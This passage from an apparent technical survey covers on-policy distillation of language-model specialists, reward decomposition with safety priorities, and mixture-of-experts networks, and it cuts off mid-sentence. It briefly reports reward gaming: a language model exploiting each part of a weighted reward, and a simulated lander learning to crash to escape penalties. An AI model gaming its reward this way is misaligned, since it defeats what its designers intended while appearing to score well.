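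Developers of large language models now use this method widely. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Starting from a shared model, developers train separate specialists by reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding, web search and other domains. In on-policy distillation, the student then writes its own answers, and the specialist for that domain supplies feedback on each token. The student learns to reduce

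D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a possible next token v, and the sum covers all such tokens. This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree exactly. If a student robot gives left and right 50% each and its teacher gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51. Because the student practises in the situations that its own behaviour leads to, the teacher can correct the mistakes it actually makes. But D contains no measure of success, so the student learns to copy a teacher's errors as faithfully as its skills.

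*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models, describes merging more than ten specialists this way. Distillation replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks that had been used to train the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending each prompt to exactly one of twelve specialists.

The clearest figures from before and after a merger are in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. It compares benchmark scores for the student before distillation, the best teacher for each benchmark, and the student afterwards. These are seven of the twelve comparisons:

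| Benchmark | Skill | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench | Using tools in conversation | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
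| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Difficult requests | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | Creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The merged student beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks, but on BrowseComp it closed less than a third of the gap. In five of the comparisons, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, so those scores show whether the student kept a skill it already had. It lost some of its skill in creative writing. Safety was one of the domains for specialist training, but none of the twelve benchmarks tests it, so the results don't show whether that training carried over.

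*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with adding together the specialists' changes to the original network's weights, and with training a single model by reinforcement learning on all the domains at once (mixed training). The comparison covered five domains and two model sizes. The three methods' average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but their scores on individual skills differed much more. With the smaller model, the specialist scored 49.0 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. The distilled student scored 47.3, compared with 41.0 for combined weights and 39.8 for mixed training. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, however, the larger model scored 45.7 with mixed training, compared with 39.2 for the specialist and 37.1 for the distilled student.

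Training on science and code improved mathematics, a benefit that a student copying a mathematics specialist largely misses. Instruction following got little help from other domains, so it gained more from a dedicated teacher. Distillation also took the most computing overall. Merging the specialists took little, but when the training of all five is included, distillation used nearly twice as much computing as mixed training for the smaller model.

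### Skills lost in merging

A student may learn unequally from its teachers even when each prompt goes to the right one. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) describes mergers in which feedback on instruction following varied several times more widely than feedback on mathematics and dominated the student's training. The merged student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage and did no better than a student trained by only the best single teacher. Scaling each domain's feedback according to its spread improved the result, mainly by reducing the instruction-following feedback. Some developers first combine the specialists' weights to give the student a better start, as in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026). According to *P²-MOPD* (2026), distillation from such a start can still leave one domain far behind and weaken a skill that the combined model had.

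Skills that no specialist teaches can also be lost. To add one specialist's skill at following instructions to the language model Instella-MoE, its developers used the frozen earlier model as the teacher for everything else (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes a similar precaution in Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from the chip company NVIDIA.

Tests close to the training material can miss a specialist's losses on other problems. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics specialists from one model and distilled each into a copy of that original model. On familiar tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original model, and their teachers scored 11.4 points below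 it.

Wang and colleagues counted a test as familiar only if all three specialists scored above 97% of the original model's result, so the teachers' losses on the other tests are partly a product of the definition. Another of their experiments is less open to this objection because it used a larger teacher that was better than the student on most of the tests, including the hard ones. The student still finished 3.0 points below its own starting level on the competition problems, so the loss did not come only from copying a worse teacher.

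Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss in factual recall or in reasoning over long documents, though their training covered neither. They ran these checks only on their smaller model, and they tested different skills from Wang and colleagues' competition problems, so the two results don't contradict each other. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the losses disappeared when they combined a stronger teacher with broader training material.

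Tasks that need two skills at once were harder. Wang and colleagues trained students to merge pairs of skills from separate teachers, and the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on tasks that required both skills. One student learned from a coding teacher and a long-document teacher, and improved on all three tests of the separate skills. But on coding tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as before the merger and worse than either teacher.

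## Training specialists for different parts of the reward

Most rewards are sums of several parts, such as a bonus for each delivery and a penalty for each collision. A designer can train one learner on each part, have every learner score every action, and add up the scores. These specialists depend on one another more than specialists for different actions or situations do. For example, a learner trained only on the collision penalty gets no reward for moving the robot.

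### Adding up the values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a simple form of this design. The reward is a sum of n parts,

r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

Learner j estimates action values Qⱼ(s, a) for its own part, and a central arbiter picks the action with the highest total,

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

If a trolley stands behind the blind corner at the hospital junction on one trip in ten, a delivery learner would value left at 7.29 and right at 5.90, and a collision learner would value left at −0.90 and right at 0. The totals are 6.39 for left and 5.90 for right, so the robot goes left, as a single learner would.

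Saphal and colleagues warned against comparing action values from ensemble members that trained independently. Adding the specialists' action values is safer here because every part is in the units of one reward. For any fixed policy, the value of the whole reward is exactly the sum of the values of its parts, but this holds only if all the learners evaluate the same policy.

Values also give the arbiter more information than recommendations would. If one learner recommended left and the other right, the arbiter couldn't weigh left's advantage of 1.39 for deliveries against its disadvantage of 0.90 for collisions.

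The design is attractive mainly because each learner can ignore whatever doesn't affect its part of the reward. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot collecting fruit on a grid of 100 squares. With ten fruits, a single learner faces 10²² possible states. A learner responsible for one fruit faces only 10,000, because it needs to know only the positions of the robot and that fruit.

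### Three assumptions about later actions

An action's value depends on what the agent does next, and no single learner controls that. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, compare three assumptions that the learners, which they call advisors, can make about it. In each case, learner j moves its estimate towards its own reward plus γ times a value for the next state s′:

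| Assumption | Who chooses the later actions | Value of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Learner j | The highest Qⱼ(s′, a′) over all actions a′ |
| Agnostic | Chance | The average of Qⱼ(s′, a′) over all actions a′ |
| Empathic | The arbiter | Qⱼ(s′, a*), where a* has the highest total value |

Egocentric planning applies ordinary Q-learning to each part of the reward. Each learner's values converge, provided that its own inputs are enough to predict what follows. However, the sum of the learners' separate maximum values is at least as large as the best total for any single action, and usually larger when their best actions differ. The sum is then too optimistic, because it assumes that every learner's preferred action will be taken.

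Agnostic planning is also guaranteed to converge, and it avoids this optimism because the summed values are exactly the value of acting at random from then on. Choosing the action with the highest summed value is at least as good as acting randomly, but it can be far from the best policy, especially near danger. Suppose one of the robot's three actions beside a stairwell leads to a fall with a penalty of 10. Agnostic planning assigns the fall a one-in-three chance, so it lowers the value of any move towards the stairwell by 0.9 × 10/3 = 3, even though the arbiter would never choose the action that leads to the fall.

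In empathic planning, each learner evaluates what the arbiter will actually do. Laroche and colleagues prove that the total of the learners' values then converges to the optimal values if every learner observes the full state. Russell and Zimdars had reached a similar result with Sarsa, a method that updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues added a proof in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) that each learner's own estimates also become correct when values are stored in a table. A learner that sees only its own part of the state has a smaller problem to learn, which is what made the design attractive, but it has to guess the arbiter's choice, so the guarantee no longer applies.

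### A robot that never leaves the junction

Egocentric optimism can stop an agent completely. Laroche and colleagues show this with three fruits around a junction, and the same arithmetic applies to a robot with three parcels. Each parcel goes to a ward two moves down a different corridor, each delivery earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the robot waits for one step, each egocentric learner calculates its value as if the robot will then head straight for that learner's ward and arrive on the third move. The three values add up to 3 × 0.9² = 2.43. If the robot instead moves towards one ward, that parcel arrives on the second move. The other two learners calculate their values as if the robot will turn round and reach their wards on the fourth, so the total is 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36. Staying has the higher total, so the robot stays, and because nothing has changed, it stays at the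 next step too.

In reality, the robot can only visit the wards in turn, delivering on the second, sixth and tenth moves. This route is worth 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹ = 1.88, and waiting one move first reduces that to 1.69. Empathic learners with full information would calculate these values, so the robot would set off.

Occasional random moves don't solve the problem. If a random move takes the robot one step into a corridor, continuing to the ward scores 1 + 2 × 0.9⁴ = 2.31 and going back to the junction scores 2.43, so the robot goes back.

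With only two wards, the robot moves. Staying scores 2.00 and moving scores 1/0.9 + 0.9 = 2.01, because approaching one goal now takes the robot away from only one other instead of two. Moving scores higher at any discount factor below 1, but this depends on the second goal remaining available. If reaching either goal ends the task and each is one move away, going to one is worth 1, while waiting appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

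A lower discount factor also gets the robot moving, because it makes the nearest delivery count for more. In the three-ward example, 0.5 or less is enough. Laroche and colleagues prove that, in tasks with no penalties where the agent can undo every move, a standstill is impossible if the discount factor is at most 1/(number of actions − 1). This general condition is stricter, requiring one third or less for four actions. However, a low discount factor makes the robot short-sighted. With a factor of 0.4, a delivery on the tenth move is worth less than 0.0003.

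### Results in mazes and games

Laroche and colleagues tested the three assumptions in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 76 positions. The player earns 1 point for each of about 38 fruits and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. Each fruit and each ghost had its own learner. With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it achieved a near-optimal score.

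Agnostic planning rarely collected all the fruit. Empathic planning came close to the best possible score at 0.9, even though its learners saw only part of the state. It also handled random noise in the rewards better than short-sighted egocentric planning, even when its own noise had 100 times the variance. The short-sighted planner was more sensitive to noise because its low discount factor gave distant fruit tiny values, which noise easily hides.

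Juozapaitis and colleagues found similar failures in two other simulations. In a grid world, an egocentric agent stopped beside the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the gold learner's estimate still included gold that the agent could collect later. In a simulated moon landing, the egocentric agent learned to crash, which ended the penalties for fuel and speed. Agents whose learners took the joint choice of action into account landed safely.

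The best-known success of reward decomposition is from 2017. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues applied it to the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate learner for each pellet, fruit and ghost. They used agnostic planning. The game either began the same way each time or from random points in a human's game:

| Player | Same start | Random start |
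|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Standard method (A3C) given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

The last row shows that knowing where the objects were did not explain the result. But the scores don't isolate the effect of dividing the reward, because the hybrid system also built nearly 1,800 small value tables, one for reaching each location on each of the game's four maps, and multiplied them by weights that the designers set for each type of object. A simpler fruit-collecting task offers a fairer comparison, because the divided and undivided learners used identical networks, and there the divided learner did clearly better.

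Van Seijen and colleagues also reached the game's maximum score of 999,990, but they did so by recording action sequences that had cleared a level and repeating them when the same level returned. This exploited the game's fixed start, so the score is weak evidence of the method's ability to handle new situations.

Simply adding the specialists' values also caused problems in Ms. Pac-Man. Scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because the penalties for approaching ghosts outweighed the value of the last few pellets and the agent struggled to finish levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the values of everything that earned points to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10.

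### Seeing which part decided

More recent systems often use one network with a separate value output for each part of the reward. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues tried this on eight simulated control tasks, including walking and landing. A straightforward version did worse than a learner with a single output for the whole reward. The learning algorithm estimates each value with two networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each part made the total too low. Using all the estimates from the network with the lower total worked better. With a further correction for conflicting updates, the divided learner slightly outperformed the undivided one overall.

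The larger benefit was in diagnosing what drives an agent's decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues measure the influence of each part of the reward by how much the preferred action would change without it. A part can have a high value but no influence if its value is the same for every action. Juozapaitis and colleagues used the separate values to find that their successful moon landers relied almost entirely on the extra rewards meant to guide learning, such as those for speed and distance from the pad. The crash penalty had hardly any effect on decisions, even near the ground. People without access to the code can also use these values. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two user studies in which showing each part's value helped participants identify what an agent prioritised.

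Language-model developers can divide the reward without training separate learners. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) have a single model grade its own attempts on several skills, then divide the reward according to the grades. Training can then reinforce the steps where the model gathered the right materials and discourage those where it misread the results. Scores rose by 11.5 points on simulated science tasks and 9.8 on a grid-navigation game, with no clear change on two research and question-answering tasks. Unlike the standard method, the new one also let the model reflect on failures and try again, so dividing the reward may not account for the whole gain.

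### Giving safety strict priority

Because the parts are added together, a large enough reward for deliveries can always outweigh the penalty for a collision. At the junction, the robot goes left because that delivers parcels sooner, even though it crashes on one trip in ten. Doubling the weight of the collision penalty changes the totals to 5.49 for left and 5.90 for right, so the robot goes right. But if the hospital later doubles the reward for urgent parcels, left scores 12.78 and right 11.81, and the robot goes left again. A much larger penalty might prevent this, but could leave the robot too cautious to finish its work, as in Ms. Pac-Man.

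Training a language model on a weighted sum of rewards has a related weakness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a reward that gave credit for citing evidence and penalised wasted steps, whether or not the final answer was correct. The model learned to exploit each part of the reward separately.

Strict priority, also called lexicographic priority, rules out trading safety for reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that in the pure form of this rule, even the smallest gain in safety outranks any gain in reward. A robot following it would take a detour of any length to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Practical methods therefore allow a small tolerance.

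Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, build the tolerance into the sum itself. For one safety part and one delivery part, the total becomes

Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q_delivery(s, a),

where c is 1 if the action's safety value is within ε of the best available safety value, and 0 otherwise. Since ln 1 = 0, permitted actions keep their delivery values. As c approaches 0, ln c falls towards minus infinity, so no delivery reward can make up for a forbidden action. With ε = 0.5, going left is forbidden because its safety value is 0.9 below the best, and doubling the delivery reward makes no difference. The agent chooses among the permitted actions at random, favouring those with higher delivery values.

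The learners train in order of priority. The safety learner trains first, without restrictions. The delivery learner then trains using only the actions that the safety learner permits, so its values reflect what the combined agent can do.

Rietz and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Combining two separately trained learners produced no collisions, but the agent sometimes got stuck inside the U because its navigation learner still chose actions as if the agent could drive straight through. Further training on the data already collected taught the agent to go around. Five alternatives, including plain addition and extra penalties for breaking the priority rule, all got worse at avoiding the obstacle as they learned to navigate. The prioritised agent remained free of collisions but took longer routes. In a robot arm simulation,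 it also stayed out of a forbidden area, while an agent based on adding values moved through it.

The designer still has to choose ε, and small losses can add up. If every decision may be ε worse than the safest one, the total loss can reach ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that is 5, or half the penalty for a collision. *LPPG-RL* (2025) instead trains a single policy and enforces the priorities during learning by looking for policy changes that respect the higher-priority parts of the reward.

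The priority rule also depends on the accuracy of the safety learner's estimates. A safety learner trained at night, when the trolley was there on one trip in twenty, would value going left at −0.45. That is within the tolerance of 0.5, so the robot could still turn left by day, when the trolley is there on one trip in five.

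## Mixture-of-experts networks: learning the division of labour

A mixture of experts learns its division of labour during training. The hospital robot's network might develop one expert for corridors and another for lifts, but only if that division helps it earn more reward. Some networks learn a recognisable division, but in the best-studied case most of the benefit had another cause.

### How the gate weights the experts

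The design goes back to Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, who published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* in 1991. In its basic form, the output for an input x is

y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. The gate computes a score sᵢ for each expert, typically by multiplying the input by a matrix of learned numbers. It then turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

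gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

In soft gating, all the experts run, and each contributes in proportion to its weight. For example, if the robot's gate gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

Large language models usually use top-k gating, which saves computing by running only the k experts with the highest scores. With k = 2, the gate drops the two lowest-scoring experts and divides the weight between the others, which get 0.73 and 0.27. With k = 1, the top expert handles the input alone. However, the output can jump when two experts are almost tied for the last of the k places, because a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other. A soft gate would only adjust their weights slightly.

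Obando-Ceron and colleagues mainly used a variant called Soft MoE, which also blends the inputs. The early layers of a game-playing network turn the screen into a grid with a list of features at each position. Each of these lists is a token. Every expert has a number of input slots, and the network computes a score zᵢⱼ for how well token i suits slot j. The slot receives a weighted average of all the tokens, in which token i has the weight

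Dᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(zᵢ′ⱼ) over all tokens i′).

Once the experts have processed their slots, each token's position receives a weighted average of all the slots' outputs. Here slot j has the weight

Cᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(zᵢⱼ′) over all slots j′).

If the robot's camera image had only two tokens, one showing a trolley and one a wall, with scores of 2 and 0 for a slot, that slot would receive a mix of 88% trolley token and 12% wall token.

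### Collapse, balance and copying

A top-k gate can collapse onto one expert. If one expert does slightly better early in training, the gate sends it more inputs. Only the experts that run on an input can learn from it, so that expert improves further and the gate sends it even more. The other experts may eventually stop running.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for using the experts unevenly. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Need Not Monopolize*, give a common form for K experts,

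L = α × K × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_K P_K),

where fᵢ is the fraction of inputs for which the gate selects expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and k = 1, perfectly even use gives a loss of α. If one expert takes every input with a probability close to 1, the loss is about 4α.

This penalty can conflict with specialisation. If the robot spends 80% of its time in corridors, a single corridor expert would be heavily overused, so the penalty pushes the gate to divide corridors among several experts. A balanced load also doesn't prove that the experts have specialised, since a gate that chose experts at random would balance the load too.

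Experts can be near-copies of one another. Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Different*, measured this in robot controllers that learn by imitating demonstrations. Each controller sums the weighted outputs of four jointly trained components. On two benchmarks, the average cosine similarity between the components' outputs was 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The four components scored about 1.1 on a measure that runs from 1 for identical components to 4 for fully independent ones.

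Laprevotte and colleagues then penalised overlap between the outputs directly. The weakest penalty they tested on these benchmarks cut the similarity to 0.32 on one and 0.25 on the other. Average success rose from 17.8% to 23.2% on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, but fell from 56.1% to 55.3% on the simpler RLBench tasks, so more distinct components don't always make a better controller. On a real robot arm, the controller flipped a cup in 19 of 25 trials with the penalty and 15 of 25 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

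Another approach changes which examples each expert learns from. In *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026) have the gate learn a probability distribution for each expert over the situations in the training data. Each expert trains mostly on the situations its distribution favours. The training objective rewards an expert for covering situations that the others neglect, and for not narrowing its range too much. After training, the gate chooses one expert for the current situation by comparing the distributions. This method, too, learns from demonstrations rather than rewards.

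### Bigger networks that play better

Making a deep reinforcement learning network larger often makes it worse. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether experts could prevent this on 20 Atari games, with five random seeds for each design. They replaced the second-to-last layer with a mixture in which each expert was as large as the original layer. For comparison, they widened the original layer until it had about as many parameters as the mixture.

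The clearest results came from Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Going from one soft expert to eight raised its score by about 20%, while making the ordinary layer eight times wider lowered it by about 40%. The soft mixture also scored higher than the ordinary network across 60 games. Rainbow with top-1 gating improved on the ordinary network too, but adding more experts didn't improve it further. Load-balancing losses didn't help either, so uneven use of the experts was probably not the main problem.

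In a test limited to 100,000 steps of experience, the designs performed about equally well, but the mixtures did better when training continued to 50 million steps.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggested that the mixture helped by organising the network into sparse, structured parts. But two of their results gave reason to doubt that the experts were dividing the labour. Rainbow improved even with a single soft expert, when no division was possible. Going from one expert to eight also made the layer eight times larger, so the comparison didn't separate the effect of the number of experts from that of their total size.

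### Testing what caused the gain

Several of the same researchers then took the mixture apart. In *Don't Flatten, Tokenize!*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) started from Rainbow with four soft experts and changed one feature at a time, again on 20 games with five seeds:

| Change | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pick whole tokens instead of receiving blends | Lower scores, but still well above the ordinary network | That blending explains the whole gain |
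| Each expert gets as many slots as there are tokens | Little change | That limited space helps by forcing experts to specialise |
| Each expert becomes wider | No collapse in performance, unlike the ordinary network | That the mixture works only because its experts are small |
| The ordinary network gets the mixture's extra layer | No improvement | That the added depth explains the gain |
| The number of experts increases | Little gain beyond four | That the benefit keeps growing with the number of experts |
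| One expert, four times as wide, replaces four | About the same score | That the gain requires several experts |

The remaining difference was how the network handled the image. An ordinary network flattens the grid of features into one list before the next layer. If the grid has 10 × 10 positions with 32 features each, the list has 3,200 numbers, and connecting it to 512 units takes about 1.6 million weights. A network that keeps the positions as separate tokens can apply the same 32 × 512 weights, about 16,000, at every position.

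Sokar and colleagues tested this without any experts. They fed separate tokens to a simplified Rainbow and summed or averaged the results. This alone could improve scores significantly, although the effect depended on the network and on whether they summed or averaged. In a separate test with one expert, scrambling the features before dividing them into tokens gave the worst results of any scheme they tried. The network therefore benefited from keeping related features together, not just from having smaller pieces to process.

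The evidence that the experts were redundant is indirect, because it comes from one large expert matching several rather than from a comparison of the experts' outputs like the one Laprevotte and colleagues made. The conclusion also doesn't fully fit an earlier finding by Obando-Ceron and colleagues that eight experts did just as well when each was an eighth of the usual size. That finding suggests that several small experts may beat one expert of the same total size. The results also varied by algorithm. In plain DQN, one wide expert brought no clear improvement, but four experts had brought little either.

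*Mind the GAP!* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) traced the problem to the connection between the image layers and the layers that follow. Enlarging only this connection hurt performance as much as enlarging the whole network by the same number of parameters. Removing most of the weights there let the network grow without losing performance.

They then replaced the mixture with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all grid positions. In the example above, this leaves 32 numbers instead of 3,200. Pooling has no experts or gate, yet it allowed larger networks to play better and required less computation than the more complicated methods. It also discards the position of each feature, so preserving the layout of the screen can't fully explain the earlier gains. The successful designs share a small, orderly connection that doesn't mix unrelated features. For Atari, then, the improved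 scores are not evidence that a network had learned to divide its work.

### Driving and walking on changing ground

A division of labour has a clearer purpose when the task changes abruptly. In *SAC-MoE*, D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated racing car on a track with patches of different grip. The car couldn't observe the grip directly or know where it would change. Its controller has four experts and a gate that uses two of them at a time. They trained it with a load-balancing loss and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method in which one network chooses actions and others estimate their values.

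D'Souza and colleagues compared it with ordinary SAC, with SAC that received the true grip as an input, and with separately trained specialists for each surface. The specialists had a perfect selector that always knew the current surface. These are the crash rates over 200 test episodes, on arrangements of surfaces that were not in the training set:

| Grip on the track | Ordinary SAC | SAC told the grip | Separate specialists | SAC-MoE |
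|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 2% | 8% | 89% | 0% |
| Low only | 100% | 97% | 19% | 81% |
| Low and medium | 82% | 61% | 100% | 24% |
| Low and high | 97% | 95% | 100% | 67% |
| All three | 73% | 66% | 100% | 40% |

The separate specialists were by far the best on low grip alone, but crashed every time the surface changed during an episode. They had never trained on a change of surface, so even perfect selection could not prevent the crashes. In a simpler driving example, the selector sometimes trapped the car at a boundary by switching back and forth between two policies with conflicting aims. Training the experts together on tracks with surface changes gave the mixture experience of these transitions.

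The choice of training tracks also affected the results. SAC, SAC told the grip and SAC-MoE in the table were trained on a schedule that usually selected the track arrangement with the lowest recent score. When D'Souza and colleagues chose arrangements uniformly at random, SAC-MoE also crashed in practically every test with mixed surfaces. On a second track with an unfamiliar layout, SAC-MoE had a smaller advantage over ordinary SAC, crashing in 40% of tests with all three surfaces, compared with 52% for SAC.

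In a second simulation, of a two-legged walker, the mixture covered 32.5 metres in easy conditions with uniformly high friction, while the three alternatives covered 37.3 to 39.5. When the ground alternated between high and very low friction, the mixture covered 28.5 metres, compared with 18.1 for the controller that was told the friction and 5.6 for ordinary SAC. D'Souza and colleagues acknowledge that the policy is more cautious than it needs to be, because it can't tell what surface is coming.

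A plot of which experts the gate used at each level of friction showed that very different surfaces activated different experts, while similar surfaces activated similar ones. Removing an expert and measuring what the car could no longer do would test whether the car needed those differences, which the plot can't show. The baselines also didn't include a single network as large as the mixture, so some of the gain could come from extra capacity.

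### A humanoid with a terrain-sensitive gate

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CMoE*, did compare their mixture with a single network that had the same number of parameters. They trained a simulated humanoid robot with five experts and a soft gate to cross stairs, gaps and hurdles. In a plain mixture, the gate gave each expert nearly the same weight on every terrain, so they added a contrastive loss that matches the gate's output to an encoding of the height map around the robot. This trains the gate to produce similar weights on similar ground and different weights on different ground.

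| Terrain | Single network, same size | Plain mixture | CMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 96.6% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| Stairs up | 48.1% | 79.8% | 88.6% |
| Stairs down | 48.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Irregular bumps | 100.0% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Gaps | 22.1% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Hurdles | 77.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Gaps and steps | 27.6% | 60.5% | 76.7% |
| Narrow bridge and steps | 38.8% | 66.2% | 74.7% |

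Average success over the eight terrains was 57.4% for the single network, 83.8% for the plain mixture and 90.6% for CMoE. About four fifths of the total improvement came with the plain mixture, whose gate gave the five experts nearly the same weights on every terrain. Such a mixture behaves much like a redundant ensemble, so most of the gain may have come from averaging or easier training rather than from specialisation. The plain mixture also lacked CMoE's terrain encoder, so the remaining 6.8 points can't be attributed to the contrastive loss alone.

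Evidence about what the experts did is stronger here than for the racing car. Plots of the gate's weights showed one expert becoming active on upward slopes and hurdles. Ma, Chen and colleagues removed that expert's output and left the rest unchanged. The robot then failed to lift its leg high enough for a step up and fell, but could still walk downstairs. This shows that the robot needed the expert to climb. The success downstairs is less informative, because the gate already gave this expert little weight there. The researchers tested only one expert this way and described the outcome without giving success rates.

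The controller also worked on a real Unitree G1 robot, which crossed gaps of 80 cm and climbed steps of 20 cm.

### Experts for phases of a movement

The experts in AdaMoE, a system by Shen, Liu and colleagues, are "action-specialised" in a different sense from Leem and Kim's traders. No expert has an assigned action. AdaMoE extends π₀, a vision-language-action model like Zhu and colleagues' general policy. One expert always runs, and a gate chooses among four others, all of which start as copies of a layer in π₀. The system learns from demonstrations rather than rewards.

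To reduce the conflict between using experts evenly and performing well, AdaMoE separates choosing an expert from weighting it. A selected expert's weight is its gate probability plus an adjustment from a second small network that plays no part in selection. The load-balancing loss can then influence which expert runs without fully determining how much it contributes.

AdaMoE raised average success from π₀'s 94.2% to 96.0% on the simulated LIBERO tasks, and from 40.4% to 49.7% on 19 harder simulated tasks. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 143 of 200 trials, compared with 100 for π₀. Changing the strength of the load-balancing loss modestly reduced success on LIBERO, to 94.5% when the loss was ten times weaker and 95.1% when it was five times stronger.

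The cause is less certain because of an accidental control, in which an ordinary gate collapsed onto a single expert and the model still scored 94.9% on LIBERO, better than π₀. Shen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the gate helps by scaling the expert's output, even when it always selects the same expert. Extra parameters may also explain the result, because π₀ was smaller than the mixtures. The separate weighting also seems to matter less than the paper reports. The paper gives an average of 94.4% for an ordinary balanced mixture, but the four scores it lists for that mixture average 95.3%, which would reduce AdaMoE's lead from 1.6 points to about 0.7.

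Plots of expert use over time show that, across several tasks, one expert is used more when the arm positions an object and opens its gripper. The experiments didn't test whether removing this expert made those movements worse.

### When sampling and training use different experts

Top-k gating also creates a numerical problem in reinforcement learning for large language models, however well the experts specialise. Training normally uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate how to update the model. Both run the same model, but they perform the arithmetic in slightly different orders, so their rounding errors differ. The effect is small in an ordinary network, but in a mixture of experts it can change which expert is selected when scores are nearly tied. The training program then updates an expert that wasn't used to generate the answer.

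Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then passed the same text through the training program. About 10% of the gates selected a different set of experts. Because every token passes through many gates, 94% of tokens were routed differently by at least one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was about 2.4 times as large as in a smaller model without experts.

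Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts ran while the model was generating text and makes the training program use the same ones. The training program still calculates how much weight each of those experts gets, so the gate can keep learning. Replay halved the divergence, bringing it close to that of the model without experts, and slowed training by about 3%.

One set of experiments used GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. Training collapsed after 60 steps, and the best average score on four mathematics tests was 62.2. A standard correction for the mismatch postponed the collapse to step 105, and the best score reached 66.2. With replay, training stayed stable for all 180 steps, and the best score reached 71.8. Replay also prevented a collapse when the model trained on repairing software, and raised its score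 on SWE-bench Verified from 31.8% to 38.6%. Each mathematics score is the highest point of a single training run, so the scores are better evidence that replay prevented collapse than of how much it improved the finished model.

### Why replay helps, and what it distorts

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain the instability through the importance weight. This number corrects for the fact that the model being updated is not exactly the one that wrote the answer. For each token, it is

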